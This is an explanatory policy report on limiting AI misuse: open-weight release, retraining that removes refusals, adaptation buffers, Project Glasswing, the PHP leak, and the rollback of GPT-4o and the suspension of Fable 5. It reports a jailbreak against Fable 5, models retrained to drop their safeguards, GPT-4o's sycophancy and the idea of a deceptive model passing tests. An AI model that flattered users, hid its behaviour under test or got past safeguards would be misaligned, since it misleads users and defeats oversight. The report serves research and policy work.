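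The effect was smaller on new questions, which are a better test of whether a model has learned a subject. Filtering had put the model 14.7 percentage points behind the unfiltered one, and rescaling cut the gap to 6 points. Because there were only three runs each and results varied by several points between runs, the remaining gap could be a real benefit of filtering or mostly chance. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. With a longer attack, the gap might narrow further or persist.

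The paper also gives a more general proof by constructing a model that holds no information about the answers to a task but still learns them in a single training step. This is possible because harmless training can supply everything a task requires except the last adjustment. A developer who shows that the information is gone therefore cannot infer from that alone that an attacker will need a long time to restore it. The proof does not show that every filtered model is easy to retrain.

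*Deep Ignorance* measured its tenfold advantage against defences that other researchers had added after training, whereas Rosati and colleagues compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Rescaling alone gave the filtered model no new knowledge. Removing such a model's refusals makes it willing to help, but it still knows little about the subject, so the user must find the missing material and train the model on it. That extra work will stop some people, at least until someone more capable publishes a retrained version.

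Another defence, called "weight locking", alters a model's weights so that later training works badly. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), it can make standard retraining less effective at restoring dangerous abilities in models that work with genetic sequences, without changing how the models behave on release. This finding is limited to standard retraining, and an attacker may find a way to reverse the alterations first.

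### What people can still do about open-weight models

Because no safeguard reliably survives once a model can be downloaded, the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to control access. Testers should therefore examine what the model could do after someone has altered it. Casper and colleagues recommend letting testers modify the weights, as an attacker would. But Casper says few developers have adopted such tests and experts have not agreed on which are best.

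A test of the unaltered model can understate its ability, because a grader that counts only correct answers treats a refusal as a wrong one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this on one biology test by separately reporting how often the model Beam refused and how accurate it was when it did not. The report also compares Beam with twelve open models to show what it adds to those people can already get. Such comparisons are reasonable for a single release, since a model no better than those already available gives an attacker little additional help. But if every developer relies on them, open models could become much more capable through a series of small steps without any one release looking dangerous.

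Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of hosted models, who can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access. They apply this recommendation to misuse and accidents but not to the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than other forms of release do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after an open release. Özcan and colleagues note that it calls for developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model.

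A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later if it finds nothing alarming. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic's results from September suggest that two weeks were not enough, or that no delay would have been, because other people can alter the weights so easily. Such a delay is most useful when the developer is willing to cancel the release. A developer could also keep some control by publishing part of a model and keeping the rest on its own servers, but Casper says researchers still have to make such split models secure and efficient.

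After a model is released, much depends on the companies that host and run it. Download sites can take down models that people have modified for abuse, and cloud companies can check customers who run large models. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who want a modified model for a crime give up when the main sites stop carrying it. If all 100 would have done equal harm, the removal prevents 30% of the harm, even though the model is still available elsewhere. In practice, the people who give up are probably the less capable ones, so removal would prevent a smaller share of the harm from sophisticated attacks than from harassment or fake intimate images.

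Liability can give these companies a reason to take care. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for the damage it causes, and he would extend liability to platforms that host unverified deployments. A hospital supplier that adapts an open-weight model would then have to check whether the model's safeguards still work. An anonymous criminal has much less reason to fear a lawsuit, and Gomes accepts that liability leaves non-commercial misuse largely unaddressed. He suggests addressing that misuse through the chips that run models, which could be built to verify and record what they are being used for. Many chips already in use could not do this, and the checks would raise questions about civil liberties.

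Old models may also fall out of use as better ones appear. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced models less than a year old. This is limited evidence, because the figure counts new downloads and not the copies people already have, and the other five models did not fit that description. Replacement helps most with accidental harm, because users who switch to a newer model are no longer exposed to the old one's flaws. It does little against misuse if the newer model is more capable and its safeguards are just as easy to remove, and criminals may switch sooner than other users.

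Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to encourage replacement by making safer open-weight models a national priority. Most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and he expects China to dominate the field if the United States does nothing. A good American model could draw ordinary businesses away from less careful developers, but someone looking for a model without safeguards could keep using the Chinese ones.

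### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models, unlike hosted ones, let researchers examine a model's internal workings, test a developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments. Although Casper and colleagues are concerned about misuse, they credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt one that no large developer would adapt for them. Such users also benefit because the provider cannot change the model or shut it down, an advantage that AISI recognises, according to The Decoder.

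Publishing weights also spreads power over AI more widely. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host major public cloud facilities, and that 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, so they must either adapt a published one or send their data abroad.

Defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company with its own security staff can put a new model to use far faster than a hospital can. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier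 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so slower defenders have little time to prepare.

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce safety. He expects people who lose legal access and get no supervised alternative to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and unmonitored machines, where regulators can see less. His evidence comes from related fields. American export controls on advanced chips led to smuggling, including by one network that moved at least $160 million worth of chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

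These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anything worse. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later than legal ones, and the survey did not measure how many employees obeyed the ban. Gomes argues that a restriction could add harm by hiding misuse and depriving defenders and researchers of useful models, but he does not estimate how much harm it would add or prevent. He also notes that a developer that lets customers retrain its hosted models can lose safeguards in much the same way, so keeping weights private is no protection unless the developer also supervises the retraining.

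His argument is most persuasive against a rule that one country imposes on models when equivalent ones are already available from another country. Ordinary users would lose something useful, and criminals would download the foreign model. The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability, because people who want that ability can't download an equivalent until another developer publishes one.

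## How long access restrictions last and what the delay can achieve

Keeping a dangerous model private delays others from getting the same ability, but not for long. A new ability usually appears first in one or two closed models, whose weights only the developer and its trusted partners hold. Other companies then build models that can do the same thing, some of them publish the weights, and running such models gets cheaper. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

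Training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching last year's best model costs less. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner therefore distinguishes rules for the frontier from rules for a fixed capability. A frontier rule applies to whichever models are most advanced at the time, which only a few companies can build. A fixed-capability rule applies to every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice hack a power grid, and the number of people who can build or run one keeps growing. Preventing terrorist misuse requires a fixed-capability rule, since a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors in that world would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil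 contains traces of uranium.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best measurements of the delay are for hacking. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. It matched each open model with closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

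Other estimates are similar. The research firm Lyptus put the gap in hacking ability at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data and gives a gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general. AISI's newer hacking estimate covers only two open models, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

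The effect of a gap in months depends on how fast models improve. Lyptus measures ability by the length of task a model succeeds at half the time, based on how long the task takes a person, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If the doubling time fell to three months and the gap stayed the same, closed models would manage tasks nearly four times as long as open models could, and defenders would have the same number of months to prepare for a much larger increase in ability.

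Progress may be speeding up. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two models that AISI tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

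### Falling costs and Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years. He gave a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If a task costs $1,000 today, then after three years it costs:

- $37 if costs fall threefold a year (1,000 ÷ 27)
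- $1 if they fall tenfold (1,000 ÷ 1,000)
- about 4 cents if they fall thirtyfold (1,000 ÷ 27,000)

Running the task against 1,000 targets would cost $37,000 at the slow end of the range and $37 at the fast end.

Other figures suggest that Hanson's range is reasonable. The 280-fold fall that Gomes cites for models as good as GPT-3.5 works out at about nineteenfold a year. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost 28 cents, while Claude Opus 4.5, only five months older, cost $12.50. The gap was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12, and Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17. These are list prices, which also reflect how much profit each company wants.

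Hanson concludes that a rule aimed at a fixed level of ability must cover more people every year, with no obvious limit. Regulators might begin with a few firms and their data centres, but they would later have to watch ordinary chips and much ordinary software, because no clear line separates AI from other programs. He thinks the rule would have to bind so many countries that it would amount to a world government. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would avoid part of this problem, but Hanson argues that if it held those models back, other developers would catch up and it would have to cover them too.

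In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) accept much of this. They agree that a rule based on an absolute level of ability would eventually apply to small organisations and perhaps individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think rules based on relative ability may stay workable for longer, provided society also prepares for the abilities that spread.

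Some readers think governments could enforce a lasting restriction. A commenter on *Falling AI costs and the proliferation of offensive* hopes that the United States and China will restrict dangerous AI together, since neither wants others to have it, but admits that this looks unlikely now. A reader of Hanson's blog replied that even a temporary slowdown would reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which was the main subject of Hanson's writing. The reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to careless mistakes, which companies could avoid if they had time to apply safety methods they already know.

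Falling costs are also less of a problem for safety than they seem, because they include the falling price of hosted models with safeguards, and a model that refuses to help is no use to a criminal. The risk of misuse depends on the cost of a capable model without working safeguards, which for most people means an open model.

A fixed ability can also become less dangerous over time. A model's ability to exploit a certain browser flaw is harmless once everyone has patched the browser, however cheap the model becomes. A restriction may therefore need to last only until the defence is ready. Hanson's argument is strongest where no such defence is coming, because the restriction would then have to last indefinitely.

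### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when an ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She proposes two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the ability's spread, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and testers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts earlier.

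Suppose defenders need nine months to protect a system but have a buffer of only six months before attackers gain a new ability. Attackers can then use that ability against unprotected targets for three months. A restriction that extends the buffer by two months cuts this to one month. If the defenders never start work, the same restriction only delays the attacks by two months. If protection takes five years, two extra months barely reduce the total exposure.

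Bernardi and colleagues give a fuller account of what defenders can do. They describe a chain that runs from the development of an ability, through its spread and its use, to a first harmful event and then the wider damage. Restrictions on models act on development and spread. What they call adaptation acts on the later links, and they divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Take a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

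- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can stop publishing its employees' contact details, and the police can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, install warning tools and let very few people open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the thief does not know which to trust.

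Like DNA screening, these measures still apply when people switch to an open model, but they depend on many organisations carrying them out. Toner's examples for hacking include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in the field and offers these only as a sketch.

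Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive at once. She still prefers this strategy to an indefinite ban on access, which she expects to become more invasive and less effective.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest attempt to use such a buffer began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.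 Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported both flaws to the maintainers, who fixed them before Anthropic made them public.

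By late May, Anthropic had reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Partners could often repair their own products quickly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

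Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, have been much slower. These figures are from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its reports to open-source projects, as of November 2. The figures include flaws of every severity, and some of the reports came from other Claude models.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
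| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws had a known repair. If maintainers made all 629 repairs since April, they averaged about 90 a month, and the other 4,458 reports would take roughly four more years at that pace. This estimate overstates the remaining work because some reports are false alarms, maintainers may decide that others need no repair, and Anthropic does not know about every repair. But the repaired flaws may still be present on many computers where the fixes have not been installed.

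The shortage is mainly of people to repair flaws. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Another few months of restricted access would help these maintainers somewhat, but more paid staff might help more.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, and coded fingerprints of the others that let outsiders check later disclosures. This partly answers his complaint about secrecy, but the rate of repair remains low.

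Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and some evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of Anthropic's published analyses. But those models were analysing flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, and recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI thinks the many discoveries may partly reflect how much the project spent on searching.

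The evidence of an advance is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If public models could already find flaws, the restriction mostly delayed attackers' ability to turn them into working attacks. That delay is still valuable, because an attacker needs both a flaw and a way to exploit it.

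When the public got a comparable model depends on the test:

- In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring, succeeded in three of ten.
- By July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, according to SC Media. OpenAI kept the model's strongest defensive functions for approved customers.
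- Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published the weights after its launch in July, completed the same network attack once in ten attempts. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never gained full control on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so on 20 of them on average.
- By September Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, as having hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos.

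The public could therefore use a hosted model of about this ability within three months and download one within about five. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months. The restriction probably delayed access to the strongest version of these abilities, but it did not give defenders enough time to fix most of what they had found.

### The PHP emergency

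Finding flaws quickly can be dangerous if news of them spreads faster than the repairs. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz had found two critical flaws in August with help from an OpenAI project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, secretly prepared a repair with companies that distribute PHP and planned to release it on October 22.

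Information about the flaws leaked two days early. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), a Japanese report of the foundation's account, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of October 20. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, and people copied it before Calif deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on October 21. More than six hours before that, the security company Chainguard published software containing the fix, which attackers could study to work out what the flaw was.

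Someone may have known the details even earlier, because Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17. Nobody has explained how the attacker got them. After the official release, the internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours, and later millions. Many organisations, including the Metropolitan Police in London and Dutch government services, took websites offline while they installed the fix.

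The repair was hard to spread because so many sites ran old software. Nearly 73% of PHP installations used versions that no longer received official updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and had known about the underlying memory problem since 2024. Website owners who rented shared servers had to wait for their hosting company to install the repair. Even people who had installed it could not always confirm that they had, because PHP's version numbers were unreliable, as ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports.

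Far fewer attacks succeeded than many people had feared. Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The largest known campaign took control of 24 firewalls, devices that filter a network's traffic, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. An exploit that worked on one server rarely worked on the next unless attackers adapted it, because each server arranges its memory differently.

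Hacktron, a security company, tested whether AI could do this adaptation. The most advanced models did it within hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. The gap between closed and open models may therefore have protected some websites during the weeks it took their owners to install repairs. Hacktron does not show that this is why there were so few break-ins, and it expects the gap to narrow. If a similar leak happens after open models have caught up, owners may have hours rather than weeks to repair their sites.

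The PHP flaws differed from the first Mythos discoveries mainly in when their details became public. Anthropic described the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws after maintainers had repaired them, while details of the PHP flaws got out before most website owners could do anything. Restricting access to a model does not prevent this kind of leak, because the people who leaked the details had learned them legitimately or could infer them from the repair. More ordinary preparation would have helped, such as using supported software, turning on automatic updates and setting stricter agreements on when companies may publish a fix.

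### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued for several such measures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* holds that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they argue that this does not mean misuse will also spread slowly, since a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool.

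They argue against relying on restrictions because restrictions fail all at once. States can control nuclear weapons to some extent because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to hold for a few months at most, and a cheaper training method could suddenly make them useless. Stopping AI from spreading for longer would require governments to license models, ban some open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. Resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, would help regardless of where an attack came from.

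Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has already adapted to powerful hacking tools. Anyone can download programs that test software automatically, and these have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. The two want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which can't afford it themselves. They also accept that short restrictions can help by giving defenders time.

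Public models with similar abilities soon followed Mythos Preview, which fits their estimate of how long restrictions last. No cyber catastrophe came with these models, but this is only weak evidence that society has become resilient. The hosted models had safeguards, attackers take time to learn new methods, and the PHP flaws happened to be hard to exploit. The comparison with older testing tools also applies better to finding flaws than to writing exploits, where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance.

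Slow diffusion has turned out to hurt defenders. A hospital that needs months to approve new software also needs months to install a patch, while an attacker needs no approval. The many outdated PHP installations and unpatched open-source flaws are examples. Kapoor and Narayanan expect defences to require investment and planning, and they concede that the US government has a poor record on both. If governments do not pay for the work, a few months of delay will achieve much less than their argument requires.

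Defences can also become outdated as newer models are released. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network that AISI had hardened. They succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time against the same protections.

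The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it told organisations to review their risks. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone may be able to download this ability by mid-2027. Organisations that hardened their networks after the Mythos announcement would then also need people or software to detect and respond to intruders.

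### Where defence is slow or missing

A delay is more useful against software threats than biological ones, because a developer can write one repair and copy it to millions of machines. To protect against a new virus, researchers have to design a vaccine and test it on people, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to enough of the population. A lead of four to seven months would be short compared with this work, and AISI's estimate does not apply to biology, since AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities.

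The buffer for some biological threats may already be running out. Toner thinks the buffer began when AI companies' own tests indicated that models could soon help novices make known pathogens. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with PhDs at planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. To make a weapon, an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

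Defenders can control these physical requirements, which don't get cheaper as fast as AI does. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in the controls. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, wider monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. A few months might be enough to tighten screening rules or buy masks, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

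Restrictions on models with dangerous biological abilities may therefore need to last for years, even though falling costs and the spread of open models make them harder to maintain over time. There is a case for starting on the physical controls early, however long the restrictions hold.

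## Withdrawing or changing a model that its developer hosts

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone, even after hundreds of millions of people have started using it. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic did it with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, after an order from the US government. In both cases, carrying this out took a day or less, but it was harder to notice the problem and agree that it was one.

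### From noticing a problem to correcting it

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues gave the first full account of how a developer should correct a deployed model, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers. A new kind of misuse may appear only once the public has the model, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Other dangers arise only after release, when people find ways to get more out of the same model, such as by connecting it to tools or letting it work through many steps alone.

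Their procedure has four stages:

1. Preparation. The developer lists possible dangers, decides what evidence would trigger action and who may order it, and builds the necessary controls. It also writes into its contracts that it may restrict the service, and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff collect information about how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass serious cases to whoever can decide.
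3. Execution. The developer picks a restriction, applies it, and tells customers and the authorities.
4. Recovery and follow-up. The developer repairs the model, restores service, and uses what it has learned to improve the earlier stages.

The restrictions available in the third stage range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. A narrow restriction disturbs fewer people, but the developer has to know who or what is causing the harm. In the scenario mentioned earlier, in which emergency services keep their access, a company raises customers' hourly request limit after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes it practical to run AI agents continuously, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from journalists. It soon restores the old limit for most customers, but needs several months to identify the culprits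 and lift the limit again. The old limit had been working as a safety measure, although nobody at the company had thought of it as one, so raising it made the harm possible without any change to the model.

The framework covers only hosted models, and O'Brien and colleagues expected problems even with those. Monitoring can produce more data than staff can review, and automated systems can do damage faster than people can respond. A company that is able to withdraw a model may also choose not to, because it could lose money, harm its reputation and lose customers to a less careful rival.

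### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

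OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. During part of a model's training, the developer scores its answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score rewarded agreement and weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, might also have contributed.

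OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether people like a model's answers is badly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had only those testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the model.

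OpenAI then watched the model for two days and by Sunday had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and this change quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI did not want to cause new faults by moving so much traffic at once.

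Some people therefore had the faulty version for about five days. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in the year since GPT-4o's launch, or about one every ten weeks. If the faulty version would otherwise have stayed in place until the next update, and done the same amount of harm each day, the rollback cut exposure from 70 days to five and prevented about 93% of the harm. This rough estimate may be too high, since OpenAI could have fixed the fault some other way sooner. Still, a correction can prevent much of the harm even after every user has received the flawed model.

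The rollback worked well partly because most of the people affected had no reason to look for another sycophantic model, so it covered nearly all of the relevant use. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready. Since the company had not been testing for sycophancy, its confidence in that version must have come mainly from experience with it.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat personality, deception and reliability problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when testers' judgement was the only evidence. It planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice the difference.

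### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders that Anthropic had started in April. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

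Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

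The two sides give different accounts of the next day, Friday, June 12. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source said there had been no earlier warning.

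The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped working at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and he got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

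Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and had turned up only a few simple, known vulnerabilities. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one working demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

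David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak unimportant and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the model or paused access.

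Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the jailbreak was minor, and it may have been right about that. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The government therefore seems to have worried less about the vulnerabilities Amazon found than about the capabilities a better jailbreak might unlock in this particular model.

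### Later reporting on the government's motives

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post story which reported that Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations due to get access to Mythos Preview, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the same story, note that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

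According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, Wired identified the company as SK Telecom and reported that the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access days before the wider order. SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it to China. Another reason for the poor relations between Anthropic and the government was their months-long fight over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

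These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo points out that the Washington Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. A story in which the government decided before Amazon's warning makes Amazon look less responsible for the decision. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a similar account in public. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks (S&P Global, 2026).

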